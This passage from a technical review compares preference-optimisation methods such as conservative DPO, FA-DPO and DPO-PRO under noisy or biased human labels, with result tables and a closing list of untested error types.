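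For label flips that depend on the margin, the condition holds when annotators' preferences are less certain than those the policy implies. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, reweighting doesn't help, because DPO already accounts for the disagreement.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) compared smoothing methods with FA-DPO, their loss that estimates a flip rate for each pair. To create structured errors, they scored each pair with a formula based on features such as response length, then reversed the label of every pair whose score passed a cutoff. At a 40% noise rate, therefore, all labels were wrong in one group of pairs and none in the rest.

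The table shows how often each policy's implicit reward ranked clean test pairs correctly after training with 40% of labels flipped. HH Golden is a version of HH with a larger gap in quality between the two responses.

| Data and policy | DPO | Conservative | Robust | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden, Pythia-1B | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
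| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

Conservative DPO beat plain DPO by only 1 to 2 points, and robust DPO did worse than plain DPO in three of four rows. No single ε could match the true flip rate, which was 0 for some pairs and 1 for the others.

Smoothing helped more with response quality, at least on HH Golden. There, plain DPO's win rate against the model before preference training fell from 87% with no added flips to 27% with 40% flipped. At that noise level, the win rate was 49% for conservative DPO, 54% for robust DPO and 79% for FA-DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, both smoothing methods matched plain DPO at about 56%, while FA-DPO won 68.5%.

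The test suited FA-DPO well. Xu and colleagues limited its estimator to length features, to imitate a developer who doesn't know exactly what causes the errors. But in the example they plot, flip probability correlated at 0.95 with the average length of the two responses, so length contained most of the information the estimator needed. The estimated flip probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones.

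FA-DPO also needs a policy that has already learned something correct. On HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped, skipping the warm-up phase for the flip-rate model reduced accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%. The warm-up relies on the policy learning the right pattern before it memorises errors. If annotators share a preference for longer responses, the policy may learn that preference first, and FA-DPO's features can't represent it.

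### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation, the basis of Dr. DPO, trains a model for the worst case among all distributions within a set distance of the data. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) apply it only to the preference labels, on the grounds that a developer controls the prompts and responses but can't be sure what people prefer.

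Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from the share of votes $q$ that favor response A. It allows the true share $p$ to be anywhere that satisfies

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

and trains against whichever value contradicts the policy most. This moves the target from $q$ toward 50% by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, and the target stops there if it reaches 50%. With ρ at 0.1, a vote share of 80% gives a target of 67%, and any share between about 35 and 65% gives a target of 50%.

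DPO-PRO is therefore a form of smoothing that affects divided votes most. Ordinary preference pairs have a single label, so the share is 0 or 100%. The formula leaves those values unchanged, which makes the method identical to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest applying label smoothing to such pairs first.

The researchers tested DPO-PRO on a public health task. A policy based on Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules that decide which mothers receive calls from health workers, using data from the nonprofit ARMMAN. Another language model compared each pair of rules ten times to produce the vote shares. They then mixed each share with its opposite, so a share of 90% became 66% at a noise rate of 30%. They treated UltraFeedback the same way, but took its original shares from a reward model. The table gives win rates from a language-model judge, with ρ at 0.1.

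| Task | Noise rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Health | 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0% |

On the health task, plain DPO beat robust training without noise but lost to it with noise. Both robust methods also did better with noise than without it, DPO-PRO by 29 points. Noise can't add information about preferences, so the improvement must have another cause. At a 30% noise rate, even a unanimous vote becomes 70%, which DPO-PRO turns into a target of 56%. A target this close to 50% gives the policy little push away from the reference policy, which may have been an advantage on this task. An unreliable judge could also explain part of the result.

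The same trade-off doesn't appear on UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO led at every noise level when a reward model judged the responses, but their table shows it behind both rivals at 30% noise for every value of ρ they tried.

The 60% condition is the most relevant to shared errors because it reverses the majority on every pair. Training on these labels moves the policy in the wrong direction, so the method that learns the least from them does the least harm. As one would expect, DPO-PRO came first and Dr. DPO last, although the differences were small.

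In the bread example with the length bonus, 24% of annotators choose the better response, A. Conservative DPO with ε at 0.1 would raise the target for A to 29%, and DPO-PRO with ρ at 0.1 would raise it to about 38%. Both targets are below 50%, so the policy would still favor B.

### Human labels that contradict the reward

Programs created all the errors in the tests above, except those made by the vision-language annotator. People labeled the two Adroit robot-hand datasets, and 60% and 55% of the labels contradict the task's reward.

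Even so, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports good results on these data. In Adroit's pen task, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. The paper's method scored 70 on the dataset with 60% contradictory labels and 89 on the other. DPPO, which learns from preferences without a reward model, scored 76 and 75. LiRE, which first estimates rewards from ranked lists, scored 5 and 14.

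If the contradictions came from flipping 60% of the labels at random, a method that followed the labels would learn the opposite of the task, so the good scores need another explanation. The annotators may have been judging something useful for the task that the reward misses, such as a secure grip.

The labels may also have mattered very little. The paper's method partly imitates recorded behavior on the pen task, and imitation alone can produce a competent policy. The main experiments excluded the collection these recordings come from because of a known problem called survival instinct. A policy trained on a fixed set of recordings can behave well even when the rewards are wrong, because it learns to stay close to the recorded behavior. Training on the same recordings with randomly shuffled labels would show how much the human preferences contributed.

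The paper attributes the limited performance it reports on Adroit mainly to poor labels. As evidence, it randomly flips labels in the Quadruped task and finds that preference-based methods perform worse as the flip rate approaches 50%. But random flips don't reproduce errors that tend to favor the lower-reward option, so this test can't show what kind of errors the Adroit annotators made.

### What remains untested

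The table shows which kinds of error researchers used to test each method in the papers that introduced or compared the methods. "Depends on the pair" covers errors that are more common on close, similar or long pairs but don't favor a particular feature.

| Method | Random | Depends on the pair | Bias toward a feature | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
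| Robust DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ROPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SymPO and UDPO | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rank smoothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dr. DPO and PORT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DPO-PRO and CompassDPO | Yes | No | No | No |
| FA-DPO | No | Yes | No | No |
| RIME | Yes | Yes | No | Only errors aimed at its filter |
| CNRPO | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trimmed DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |

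The largest gap in these tests is bias toward a feature, such as length. Only the CNRPO experiments tested smoothing against this bias, and their comparison is hard to trust because their formula for conservative DPO may have its weights swapped. The formulas for ROPO, SymPO and Dr. DPO imply that all three methods should strengthen a shared bias, but nobody has measured by how much in a trained language model.

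Li and colleagues did not test label smoothing or the noise-corrected loss in their control tasks, so it is unclear whether either would avoid RIME's collapse on HalfCheetah. Smoothing doesn't reject labels, so it couldn't fail in the same way. But it also wouldn't correct the labels on the close pairs, which were all wrong in the selected group.

None of the smoothing methods has been tested with annotators whose tastes are known to differ, or on prompts with two known readings. A useful experiment would take pairs with several votes each, get reliable answers by stating each reading separately, and then train on the pooled votes with DPO-PRO, conservative DPO and plain DPO.

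Tests also usually add one kind of error at a time, while real data probably contain several. The best setting for one kind may be wrong for another. For example, a high ε in robust DPO corrects for frequent misclicks but strengthens the effect of annotators' shared preference for longer responses. Tests on a dataset with known rates of both errors would show how much of the benefit remains.
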